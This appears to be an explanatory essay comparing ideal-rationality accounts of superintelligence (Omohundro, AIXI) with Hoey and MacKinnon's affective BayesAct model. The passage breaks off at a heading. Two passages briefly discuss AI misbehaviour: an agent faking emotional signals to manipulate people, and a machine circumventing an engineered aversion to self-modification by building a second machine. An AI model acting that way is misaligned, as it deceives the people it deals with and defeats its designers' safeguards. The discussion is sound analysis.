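# Must a superintelligent system be an ideally rational agent, or does it need heuristics and emotion?

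## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers one account of how such a system would choose what to do. The system would hold explicit beliefs about the world, score every outcome on a single scale, and take the action with the highest expected score. People instead rely on rules of thumb and feelings, and theorists of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine much more capable than any person would still need either.

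Hoey and MacKinnon (2019) describe the disagreement as one about resources in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, a paper on building emotion into artificial agents. They write that some AI practitioners may argue that general intelligence does not need emotion, because a machine with enough computing power would work only from explicit descriptions of the world and choose as decision theory prescribes. Hoey and MacKinnon call such a machine an "econ". They deny that an econ could be a general-purpose member of a socio-technical system, which is a group or institution of people and machines that act on one another. They say a machine in that role also needs a simpler, emotional way of representing the world.

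There are three main views. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and others expect machines to become more like the econ, an ideally rational agent, as they gain resources and learn to improve themselves. Hoey and MacKinnon argue that a machine living among people also needs an affective layer. A third group holds that the best design for any real machine depends on that machine's limits, and may or may not include two modes of thought.

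### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, if outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ and utility u(xᵢ), the action is worth

V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If each euro is worth one unit of utility to the gambler, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and declining is worth 0, so she should take it. If a loss is twice as likely as a win, the bet is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, and she has no reason either to play or to refuse. Utility need not be proportional to money. If the €10 is her fare home and losing it would lower her utility by 30 units, the even bet is worth ½ × (−30) + ½ × 20 = −5, and she should decline.

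A decision-theoretically rational agent, or econ, always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs and utility function. It need not be selfish, since behavioural economists, as Hoey and MacKinnon note, have written utility functions that include a reward for fairness. Not everyone accepts the econ as the ideal. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (rationality in the pursuit of given ends), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces four standing challenges: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

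An agent can meet the standard without doing any sums. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions, then some utility function exists for which the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The conditions are roughly these:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle.
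- For any gamble that ranks between a better one and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.
- An agent that prefers P to Q also prefers a given chance of P to the same chance of Q, when everything else in the two lotteries is the same.

Preferences are coherent when a single utility function can describe them. The proof is about the pattern of choices and puts no condition on how the agent makes them. If a poker player folds on bad feelings and her folds happen to match the odds, she behaves as if she had calculated them.

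Hoey and MacKinnon's opponents expect agents that are both "fully denotative" and decision-theoretically rational. Being fully denotative is about how an agent represents the world, while being decision-theoretically rational is about how well its choices fit together. An argument for one does not establish the other, since a machine could have something like feelings and still behave like an econ.

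Calculating can also be a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

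### Denotative and connotative meaning

A word's denotative meaning is what it refers to, which is much the same for everybody. Its connotative meaning is the associations it calls up. *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* gives the example of "house", which refers to a sort of object but may also call up a warm and cosy home or an old, run-down tenement. The distinction owes its place in psychology to Charles Osgood, who in the 1950s worked out how to measure connotative meaning.

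Osgood had people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as clean and dirty or large and small. In one early study, described in *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026), 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 such scales. Osgood and his colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many ratings, and settled on three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). These three capture about half of the variance in the ratings, according to *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential*. Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*, reports that Osgood's later project found the same dimensions in all 30 cultures it covered.

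Hoey and MacKinnon extend the distinction from words to agents. A denotative representation is an explicit, high-dimensional description of what things are and what will happen, which an agent can use to deliberate. In their chess example, the agent represents where the pieces stand and predicts how the game will go after a given sequence of moves. A connotative representation is a low-dimensional description of how things feel. In the American survey data they use, a doctor scores 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for strength and 0.2 for activity, on scales from −4.3 to 4.3. The same scales measure both people and actions, and the scores contain no information about medicine. Harassing someone scores −3.0 for goodness, so an observer can notice a clash when a doctor harasses a patient, even without knowing anything about hospitals.

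Dodds and colleagues re-analysed ratings of more than 20,000 English words and phrases and found that the three supposedly independent dimensions overlap. Words that people rate as good also tend to get high ratings for dominance, with a correlation of about 0.49. They propose power, danger and structure as better axes. Because the raters had scored each word on only three scales, the re-analysis could rotate the axes but could not have revealed a fourth. It casts doubt on Osgood's choice of dimensions but leaves largely unaffected the more basic idea that a few numbers capture much of a word's feeling.

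Another doubt is whether people share these feelings, as they must if feelings are to coordinate a group. *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* describes connotations as varying strongly between individuals, but Heise found that sentiments about most concepts were remarkably similar across 17 cultures. Both can be right, because a culture's average can be stable while its members' associations differ a good deal.

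### Limits, shortcuts and feelings

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that traditional economics assumes an "economic man" with ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which option is best. Simon wanted a theory for organisms that lack that skill. He later called it bounded rationality, meaning choice by an agent with limited time, memory, information and computing power.

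Simon's everyday example, already in his 1953 draft of the paper, is a person selling a house. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller does not hold out for $25,000 because offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The threshold rises if good offers come easily and falls if they do not. Simon thought that chess players do something similar, looking for a "good" move rather than the "best" one. In two combinations of about eight moves that he worked through himself, he needed to explore only about 100 sequences of play for a complete analysis. Later writers turned this idea into a formal criterion called bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it has the program that does best in its environment among all those its hardware can run.

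The seller's threshold is a heuristic, a rule that saves effort by ignoring some information or skipping some computation. A heuristic need not be an emotion, although the two are easy to confuse because both save thought. For example, a chess program uses a heuristic to score a position that it has no time to play out to the end. That rule is a statement about chess pieces, as denotative as anything else in the program, and nobody would call it a feeling. So an argument that superintelligent machines will always need shortcuts does not by itself show that they will need emotion.

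Hoey and MacKinnon complain that some work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, gives standard heuristics emotional names. For instance, a count of how often the agent has tried an action becomes an appraisal of "novelty". They use "affect" more specifically, to mean feeling or sentiment that values people, actions and objects on the same few dimensions. They describe affect as a rough, heuristic guide to action, so on their account it is one kind of heuristic, though most heuristics are not affect.

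Dual-process cognition is a separate idea. It combines a fast, automatic process with a slow, deliberate one, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. For example, a commuter drives the usual road home while thinking about dinner, then meets a closed bridge and has to work out a detour. Neither process need involve emotion, and Hoey and MacKinnon point out that in many dual-process theories both work on denotative material. As they read Simon, his agent first analyses a situation explicitly and then stores the result as a habit, whereas the agent they propose forms a quick emotional impression and uses it to predict what other agents will do. Their model, BayesAct, combines that impression with explicit reasoning by Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

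"Affect" here means a function that assigns value and guides a system's actions, whether or not the system experiences anything. Hoey and MacKinnon think AI builders can sidestep the problem of consciousness. They distinguish feeling from thinking in the mind, but they don't claim that the two occupy different parts of the brain, where imaging studies have failed to find a clean division. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. In their view, every thought involves some feeling, and some thoughts involve a great deal.

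Having affect is different from modelling it in others. A good poker player can read an opponent's nerves while staying calm. Similarly, an ideally rational agent could hold detailed beliefs about what makes people angry or trusting, and use those beliefs like any other facts when it calculates what to do. If that is enough for life among people, the case for an affective layer is much weaker.

Hoey and MacKinnon grant that a purely rational agent could work out which emotional signals to fake in order to manipulate others. But they argue that emotions are very hard to fake over time and across different situations. The people around the agent would sense that something was off, even if they could not say what, and would stop dealing with it. That may well be true of human impostors, but it is much less obvious for a superintelligence, which would presumably be a better actor than any person.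 Hoey and MacKinnon cite research on ostracism, but none on how well a machine could keep faking emotions.

### What "must" could mean

The claim that a superintelligent system *must* be an econ, or *must* have emotions, could be about the meaning of "superintelligent", but Bostrom's definitions give it little support. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including social skills. This definition sets a standard of performance, and Bostrom explicitly left open how the system works and whether it is conscious. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) tied intelligence more closely to rationality, taking it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, but he added that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental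 rationality in every domain. So neither definition implies that a superintelligent system must be an econ, or that it must have emotions, unless someone first shows that no system could have superhuman social skills without them.

"Must" could also be a forecast. Perhaps competition between machines, or a machine's own efforts to improve itself, will push designs towards one type whatever their builders intended. Omohundro makes this kind of argument, and Bostrom quotes his description of the basic drives of advanced AI systems as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The last three words allow for exceptions, which a forecast can have and still be sound. Whether it is sound depends on how strong the pressures are and what a system would lose by changing in response to them.

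"Must" could also state what a particular role demands. An interpreter must know two languages, though many brilliant people know only one. Hoey and MacKinnon make this kind of claim. They give computational, evolutionary and social arguments that a machine needs affect to take part in human society as a general-purpose member. Much of the participation they have in mind is cooperation in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For example, each fishing boat on a shared lake does better by taking more fish, but if they all do this, the fish run out.

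Hoey and MacKinnon make a narrow claim, about what a machine needs to fill a particular role. An unfeeling superintelligence that only proved theorems would not be a counterexample. Their claim and Omohundro's could both be true, in which case the machines that competition favours would be poor members of society. A machine would count against Hoey and MacKinnon if it had no affective layer and still got along with people across the whole range of ordinary dealings, however long it was observed.

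## The case that more resources bring agents closer to ideal rationality

Omohundro expects machines to approach the ideally rational agent of economics, but he grants that full rationality requires too much computing power in most environments. He made his case most fully in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a book chapter that gives a formula for ideal choice and then works out the best substitute that each level of resources allows.

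### The formula for a rational action

Suppose an agent lives for N time steps. At each step t it receives a sensation Sₜ and then takes an action Aₜ. Its utility function, U, gives a number to every complete sequence of sensations it could have from beginning to end. Its beliefs form a probability distribution, P, which gives the likelihood of each sequence of sensations for any sequence of actions. Omohundro, in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a set of slides, writes the rational action at time t as

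Aᴿₜ(S₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ) = argmax Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Aᴿₜ, …, Aᴿ_N)

The sum runs over every possible series of future sensations, from Sₜ₊₁ to S_N. It is the expected utility of a bet again, except that each outcome is now a whole life history. "Argmax" means the action that makes the sum largest. The later actions have the same superscript R because the agent assumes it will keep choosing by the same formula.

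The formula needs no separate rule for learning. If a robot does not know whether a door is locked, P covers both cases at first. Once the robot has pushed the door and felt it hold, histories in which the door opened no longer match its past and drop out of the sum. Because the sum extends to the last time step, the robot will push the door just to find out whether it is locked, whenever that knowledge is worth the effort. Omohundro calls this the formula for intelligence if we ignore how much computation it requires.

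He also stresses that such an agent keeps its goals, in U, separate from its model of the world, in P. The affective ratings that Hoey and MacKinnon use don't separate the two, so a doctor's high score for goodness is both a description and a value judgment.

Choosing this way takes a great deal of computation. Omohundro himself points out that with N time steps, S possible sensations and A possible actions, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. A toy agent with ten of each faces 10¹⁰ possible sequences of sensations and 10¹⁰ possible sequences of actions. Evaluating every pair of sequences, at about ten operations per pair, takes 10²¹ operations. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about 17 minutes to choose, and one more time step would multiply the work by 110.

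### Machines with a rational designer

Omohundro therefore considers systems that are as rational as their limits allow, which he calls "rationally-shaped". He imagines a fully rational designer, the shaper, with a utility function U and beliefs P. The shaper cannot act directly, so it has to build a limited machine to act in its place.

The machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states. When the sensation Sₜ arrives, the machine moves from its current state xₜ to a new one according to a rule T, so that xₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, xₜ). A second rule, A, lists the action to take in each state. The shaper considers the class C of all machines that fit the available resources, and selects the pair of rules (A, T) that gives the largest value of

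Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

where the sum now covers every possible sequence of sensations. The shaper does all the maximising, and does it once, over whole programs. The machine only follows its rules, and it may never compute a probability in its life. This comes close to bounded optimality.

The shaper need not be a person. Among Omohundro's examples, evolution shapes organisms to survive, economies shape corporations to make profits, and parents shape children to fit into society. A self-improving AI system shapes its own future versions. He leaves out what he calls "perverse" systems, such as agents that want to be wrong about the world or to use up their resources, because an engineer can learn little about practical technology from their behaviour.

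### From constant action to full rationality

The best machine with almost no computing power takes the same action forever. In Omohundro's example, the machine moves along a finite line of positions with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right. A machine that always moves left does as well there as any superintelligence could.

With a little more computing power, an agent can be a stimulus-response machine, which looks up its action in a table. Omohundro's example is a machine on a finite grid with a reward at the centre and punishment around the edge. The machine senses only whether each of its two coordinates is negative, zero or positive. That makes nine possible readings, so a table with nine entries is enough to steer it to the centre.

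In both worlds, the designer knew everything relevant in advance. Simple learning becomes useful when some of that information is missing. In the "two-armed bandit" problem, a machine can pull either of two levers, and each pays out at odds the designer doesn't know. The best machine tries both for a while, estimates what they pay, and then settles on the better one. Quantities called Gittins indices determine exactly when it should switch.

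The next stage is deliberation, in which the machine builds models of its environment, remembers particular episodes, and reasons about what would happen if it acted in various ways. Omohundro's example is a machine that will land in one of several complex environments, chosen at random, with too little memory to store the right responses for all of them. The best design carries a compact description of each. Once the machine knows where it is, it deletes the other descriptions and expands the one that applies. This works because the machine has to reserve memory for every environment that might occur, but needs to spend time only on the one it lands in.

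The remaining systems are described more briefly and without examples. A meta-reasoning system models parts of its own reasoning and improves them, which is worthwhile if it has plenty of computing power and a long life ahead. A self-improving system can model all of its behaviour and redesign itself completely. Finally, a machine with sufficient resources uses the full formula.

Each of these designs is fully rational in some environment. Omohundro measures a task's complexity by the least computing needed to act fully rationally in it, and by that measure the line world is about as simple as a task can be. He finds similar stages in nature. Viruses behave like stimulus-response systems, bacteria can store learned information about their surroundings, and animals with advanced nervous systems deliberate.

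Omohundro expects the models inside a deliberating machine to start out crude and highly random, and to become "more symbolic and accurate" as resources and experience grow. Small models are less accurate because they have to lump different situations together, so whatever distinguishes those situations looks like chance. For example, many storms will look random in a weather model that ignores air pressure, but a model with room for pressure readings will predict some of them.

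He gives much less reason to expect symbols. A model can gain accuracy from more numbers without becoming a set of explicit statements. Yet his remark about symbols is the closest he comes in the chapter to saying that powerful machines will be fully denotative. The rest of his argument leaves the matter open, since a shaper would install an affective layer if the resulting machine scored higher than the others in the class C.

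### Why the curve rises and flattens

Omohundro plots expected utility against computing resources. The curve never falls, because a designer with more memory or time can always build the old machine and leave the surplus unused. It stops rising once the machine can run the full formula. Before that, it usually flattens as resources grow, because the first additions of computing power let the machine capture the broad structure of the environment and later ones add only nuances.

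The gains do not always flatten. Suppose a machine gets one try at a door with a ten-digit code, and its memory holds only some of the digits. With five digits stored, it has one chance in 100,000 of guessing the rest. With nine it has one chance in ten, and with all ten it is certain to get in, so the last digit accounts for about 90% of the gain.

The forecast is weaker where the curve does flatten, because computing power costs something. Omohundro himself advises adding resources only until one more unit adds as much utility as it costs. He uses this rule to explain why insects persist alongside mammals, because a small brain is the better use of resources in a simple enough niche. By the same rule, a sensible designer would stop somewhere on the flat stretch, before full rationality, unless computing were free.

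### Self-improvement as an attractor

Some of the pressure towards rationality comes from designers. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) asks readers to imagine designing Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, where a mistake could kill many people. Anyone in that position would optimise the system as well as they could. A machine that could rewrite itself would also have reason to make itself more rational.

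Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers any system that picks actions to achieve a goal, whether a neural network or a theorem prover. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. Such changes are unusually valuable, because a more efficient algorithm would improve everything the system did from then on. They are also risky, because a mistake that altered the system's goals would ruin its future by its present standards. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely and write its goals down as an explicit utility function before it changes anything.

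A machine that can modify itself has to decide what to change. If its preferences run in a circle, for example, it can waste resources or lose them to others for no gain. Business competition and natural selection also penalize such flaws, but only those that somebody is currently exploiting. A machine reading its own code could look for every flaw that anyone might ever exploit. Omohundro expects it to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The more of them it removes, the closer it comes to being an econ, an ideally rational agent.

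In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro compares rational behaviour to an attractor, like the bottom of a bowl where marbles end up wherever on the side they start. He had already made the same claim in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he wrote that self-improvement makes systems converge to an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

Omohundro's argument touches on emotion twice. In the talk, he imagines engineers giving a machine such a strong revulsion at altering its own code that the thought nauseates it. He expects the machine to treat the revulsion as an obstacle to its goals and look for a way around it, perhaps by building a second machine to do the work. He also grants that an agent may benefit from adding a taste for revenge to its own utility function, because others will be slower to harm it if they can see that it would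 punish them even to its own detriment. In the chapter, he likens this to some theories of human anger.

The weak point in the argument is the step from having flaws to removing them all. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. The proviso about repairs that take too many resources could also cover many flaws. A machine that finds a harmless inconsistency in its preferences but would need a year of computing to repair it has a good reason to leave it alone.

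Bostrom shares Omohundro's underlying idea but is more cautious for this reason. He expects many kinds of agent to seek better reasoning because it tends to help them achieve their goals, but he sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence in its beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and it saves effort. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence has serious drawbacks, an agent might even prefer less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

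Bostrom makes an exception for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence and thereby shape the future, because such an agent would value cognitive improvement very highly. This is close to the case that worries Omohundro, so Bostrom's caution applies mainly to less capable machines. But even an agent that badly wants to be more capable would presumably start with the improvements that help it most, and perfect consistency may rank low among them.

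### AIXI, the idealised limit

Omohundro's formula does not specify the agent's initial beliefs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to set them, and the resulting ideal agent is called AIXI. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that decision theory already solves the problem of how to act for an agent that knows the true probabilities. An agent that does not know them can consider every environment that a computer could simulate and give more weight to the simpler ones. Roughly, an environment starts with half the weight of another if its shortest program is one bit longer. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

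*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, suggests that AIXI may overcome every problem of earlier reinforcement learning algorithms except the computational ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum along which real machines can progress. The report calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, and a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests.

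Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg also define intelligence as that average, which counts only reward, so AIXI, a reward maximiser, has the highest possible score by construction. AIXI therefore makes the idea of a limit precise, but it is weak evidence that real machines are approaching that limit.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that even finding a policy within a small margin of the best one is undecidable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to do it in finite time. They also found a near-optimal version that is "limit-computable". A program for it would keep revising its choice and eventually settle on a good one, but in general nobody could tell when it had settled.

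Hutter reports that one cruder approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues say that approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but that the resources brute-force versions need for each equal step in intelligence grow very rapidly. They add that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain, including chess, except toy problems, and that advances have come from better starting assumptions, heuristics and simplified models. So a machine could get closer to AIXI while still relying on many shortcuts.

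AIXI is also hard to reconcile with the self-improvement argument, because an agent that can already do any amount of thinking in no time has nothing to gain from faster code. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours a variant called reflective AIXI, but concedes that this variant still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement.

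Other agents are a further problem for AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if two such agents share a world, neither agent's hypotheses include the true one. Genewein and colleagues describe the paper's extension of the theory, which allows an agent to reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

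### *Machina economicus*

Parkes and Wellman (2015) make a more modest version of the claim in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they call *machina economicus*. They suppose only that AI comes close enough to this ideal for people to find it useful to think of machines as rational, and then ask what rules should govern an economy of such machines. Economic theories devised for idealised people may fit these machines better than they fit real people.

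In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes gives online advertising as an example. Economists have long known how to design markets in which participants do best by reporting their true preferences. Such markets are rare in human societies, but search engines now run them for automated bidders.

In the same interview, Parkes says that perfect rationality is unattainable in many complex real-world settings and will almost surely remain so. His best example of success is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with restricted betting, which researchers had by then effectively solved after decades of work. Parkes and Wellman's position is easier to defend than Omohundro's because it compares machines with people and doesn't require machines to converge on ideal rationality.

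### What the argument assumes

Omohundro's progression compares machines that all have the same task, since U stays the same throughout. A general-purpose assistant has no such list of outcomes. Its owner may want to save money on Monday and be planning a wedding by Friday. A designer could fold both into one utility function, such as "do what the owner would want", but most of the difficulty would then be in working out what that is. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, or "small worlds". The mathematics probably allows more than that, since Hutter's version covers every computable task, but the claim fairly describes where anyone has managed to write the utility function down.

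The argument also assumes a designer who is already rational, and the designer's problem can be harder than the machine's. For automata with ten internal states, ten sensations and ten actions, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign actions to states and 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the transition rule, so the designer has 10¹¹⁰ candidates to choose from. Running the formula directly for ten time steps took only 10²¹ computational steps. A competent designer would take shortcuts rather than check every candidate, but might then miss the best one.

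Omohundro anticipates this objection, arguing that an effective shaper can be simpler than the system it shapes. That is true, but an effective designer may still make mistakes, and can make a machine worse by adding memory to it. The point applies even more to a machine that redesigns itself, because it has to choose changes before it is rational. It may well improve, but where it ends up could depend on its initial errors.

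Finally, the shaper's beliefs P describe an environment that does not react to how much computing power the machine has, but other agents do react. A shop assistant who cannot open the safe is less likely to be threatened than one who can, provided that the robbers know it. Learning the combination then leaves the assistant worse off, even if the assistant never uses it. Bostrom makes the related point in a footnote that the standard result that information never has negative value assumes agents are not transparent to one another.

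Omohundro's own work contains such a case. In the abstract of a 2011 talk, posted on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he says that computational limits can be a basis for cooperation. He relies on a result by the mathematician Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma when it is repeated a known number of times. Two perfectly rational players who each know that the other is rational will cheat in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Two automata with too little memory to count the rounds can cooperate. If both get enough extra memory to count them, their cooperation can break down and leave both worse off.

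## The case that a member of human society needs an affective layer

Neyman's automata cooperate because they cannot count the rounds, but Hoey and MacKinnon think people cooperate because they share feelings about what others are like and how each sort of person ought to behave. Hoey and MacKinnon also want artificial agents to have such feelings. Their computer model, BayesAct, is based on affect control theory, a sociological account of how feelings steer behaviour.

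### Affect control theory

The sociologist David Heise developed affect control theory from ratings of evaluation, potency and activity like Osgood's. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013), an early paper on BayesAct, reports that researchers have compiled average scores for a few thousand words. Averages from only a few dozen people stay stable for long periods. English speakers rate a professor (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) as about as nice as a student (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), but stronger and less active.

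These scores describe how people feel about a word out of context. An event creates a temporary impression, which can be different. If a professor yells at a student, most observers will find that professor much less nice than professors in general, a bit weaker, and more agitated. To predict such changes, researchers asked people to rate the actor, the action and the person acted upon in a few hundred short descriptions of events, and then fitted equations to the ratings. The equations take nine numbers, three for each part of the event, and return nine new ones. In the version that Hoey and colleagues use, each new number is a weighted sum of 29 terms. Some terms are single scores and others are products of scores, such as the actor's goodness multiplied by the action's goodness, which is positive when both are good or both are bad, and negative when one is good and the other bad.

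Affect control theorists call the gap between the usual feeling and the new impression "deflection":

D = Σ wᵢ · (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is one of the nine out-of-context scores, τᵢ is the matching score after the event, and the weight wᵢ is usually 1. In one of Hoey and MacKinnon's examples, a doctor talks down to another doctor, whose potency score falls from 3.0 to −0.1. That drop alone adds 3.1², or about 9.6, to the deflection.

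The theory's main claim is that people act to keep deflection low. The insulted doctor shows exasperation or indignation, and the first doctor may make up with them, which moves the impressions of both back towards how people usually feel about doctors. The theory treats an emotion as the difference between the usual feeling and the current impression. This difference has three components, so it also indicates what would help. Somebody who feels weak needs a different response from somebody who feels wicked. *EmoACT* (2025), a framework for giving artificial agents emotions, includes equations for this. They produce a low-potency emotion when a powerful individual comes across as weaker than expected, and a high-potency one when a powerless individual comes across as stronger.

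If nobody can repair the event, an observer can change a person's label instead. When a doctor harasses a patient, the identity that best fits the event scores about (−4.3, 1.4, 1.7), and the nearest word in the dictionary is "rapist". A machine that matched only feelings would make accusations this serious on very little evidence, so it would also need an explicit description of events.

Hoey and colleagues cite many studies in which people were more likely to take the actions that the equations associate with low deflection. These include studies of what mock leaders said in a simulated business game and of who spoke next in small groups. The findings are good support for the theory as a description of people.

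### Adding beliefs to feelings

Affect control theory gives each person in a scene one label and each label one set of scores. Real observers are often unsure about both, so BayesAct replaces the single values with probability distributions. In the 2019 version, the agent tracks a denotative state, X, and a connotative state, Y. X is what the people and actions in the scene are, such as a nurse or a doctor. Y is how they feel to the agent on the three dimensions.

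The agent also receives evidence about X, such as a white coat, and evidence about Y, such as a facial expression or a tone of voice. Hoey and MacKinnon consider the emotional signals essential, because without them each agent's feelings could gradually become a private code.

What they call the somatic transform links the two states:

G(x, y) ∝ exp(−(y − M(x))² / γ²)

M(x) is the average feeling people report about x, and γ sets how loosely feelings are tied to labels. G is largest when the agent's feeling matches the average feeling about the label, and it falls quickly as the two move apart. With γ at 0.3, a feeling 0.3 away from the average has about 37% of the maximum weight, and one 0.6 away has about 2%.

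An agent can use the link between labels and feelings in either direction. It can start from the label "doctor" and find the feeling associated with it, or start from a feeling and look for things that fit it. For instance, Hoey and MacKinnon ask the reader to think of something very good, a bit weak and very active, and suggest dogs, smiley faces and kids.

### The nurse or the doctor

In Hoey and MacKinnon's main example, an observer sees a woman in a white coat in a hospital and believes, perhaps because of a stereotype, that she is a nurse with probability 0.7 and a doctor with probability 0.3. Then the woman gives somebody an order, which makes her seem powerful. To keep the example simple, they use only the power dimension, on which Americans rate a nurse at 1.9 and a doctor at 2.95.

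This feeling is a bell curve over possible levels of power before the observer combines it with the labels. Hoey and MacKinnon try several centres for the curve. The highest is 5, which is extreme because the rating scale stops at 4.3. The curve's variance is 2.0 and γ is 0.3.

To update the probability of each label, the model multiplies the old probability by the value of G, averaged over all the feelings in the bell curve. For a curve with variance σ², that average is proportional to exp(−(5 − M(x))² / (2σ² + γ²)). The denominator here is 2 × 2.0 + 0.09 = 4.09, which gives these weights:

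- Nurse: 0.7 × exp(−3.1² / 4.09) ≈ 0.7 × 0.095 ≈ 0.067
- Doctor: 0.3 × exp(−2.05² / 4.09) ≈ 0.3 × 0.358 ≈ 0.107

Dividing the doctor's weight by the total gives about 0.62. The order has roughly doubled the probability that the woman is a doctor, although the observer has learned nothing about her training or duties.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Hoey and MacKinnon call 2.0 a variance but write it with the symbol that usually means a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, the variance is 4 and the probability of "doctor" rises from 0.30 to only 0.46 instead of 0.62, so the observer still thinks "nurse" is slightly more likely. The figures in another of their examples fit only if the value is a standard deviation. They also write that a feeling this extreme leaves little uncertainty about the label, but both 0.46 and 0.62 are closer to an even chance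 than 0.30 is, so the observer becomes less certain under either reading.

### How uncertainty shifts the balance

How far the feeling shifts the observer's belief depends on how sure the observer was beforehand and how vague the feeling is. With the variance still at 2.0, the same order would raise the probability of "doctor" from 0.5 to 0.79 for an observer who had no idea whether the woman was a nurse or a doctor, but only from 0.01 to 0.04 for one who was 99% sure she was a nurse. If the feeling were very vague, with a variance of 20, the original observer would move only from 0.30 to 0.33.

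Hoey and MacKinnon base their account of social behaviour on a balance between calculation and shared feelings about how people ought to act. An agent in a predictable setting has precise beliefs about what is going on and relies on calculation. When the setting is unpredictable, the agent is unsure which of many possibilities is true, so shared feelings have more influence. They expect agents in social dilemmas to cooperate more, and defect less, when the situation is less predictable.

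The shift in weight is not evidence that the second layer has to be affective. Any Bayesian model gives more weight to precise sources of information than to vague ones, and the arithmetic would be the same if Y were the woman's height. The case for feelings has to rest on their distinctive properties: they take only a few numbers to represent, they put people and actions on the same scales, and other members of the group share them.

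The role of γ is also puzzling. Hoey and MacKinnon write that γ rises as a group becomes more diverse, because people's feelings about each label vary more, and that the connotative layer helps in that case. But a larger γ also weakens the link between feelings and labels. With γ at 3, the probability of "doctor" reaches only 0.39. Feelings could still guide the agent's actions in a diverse group, but the agent could infer less from them about whom it was dealing with.

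The same balance explains the title of their paper. An agent that lacks the resources to model a complicated world can underfit, by sticking to its predictions and discounting the evidence, or overfit, by following the evidence and constantly changing its predictions. Hoey and MacKinnon suggest that liberals tend to underfit and conservatives tend to overfit. They base this on a reported correlation between conservative beliefs and acceptance of authority, and do not test the suggestion directly. Separately, they argue that a machine with two layers can fall back on rough predictions when its detailed ones fail, instead of having none it can trust.

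### Emotion as an interrupt

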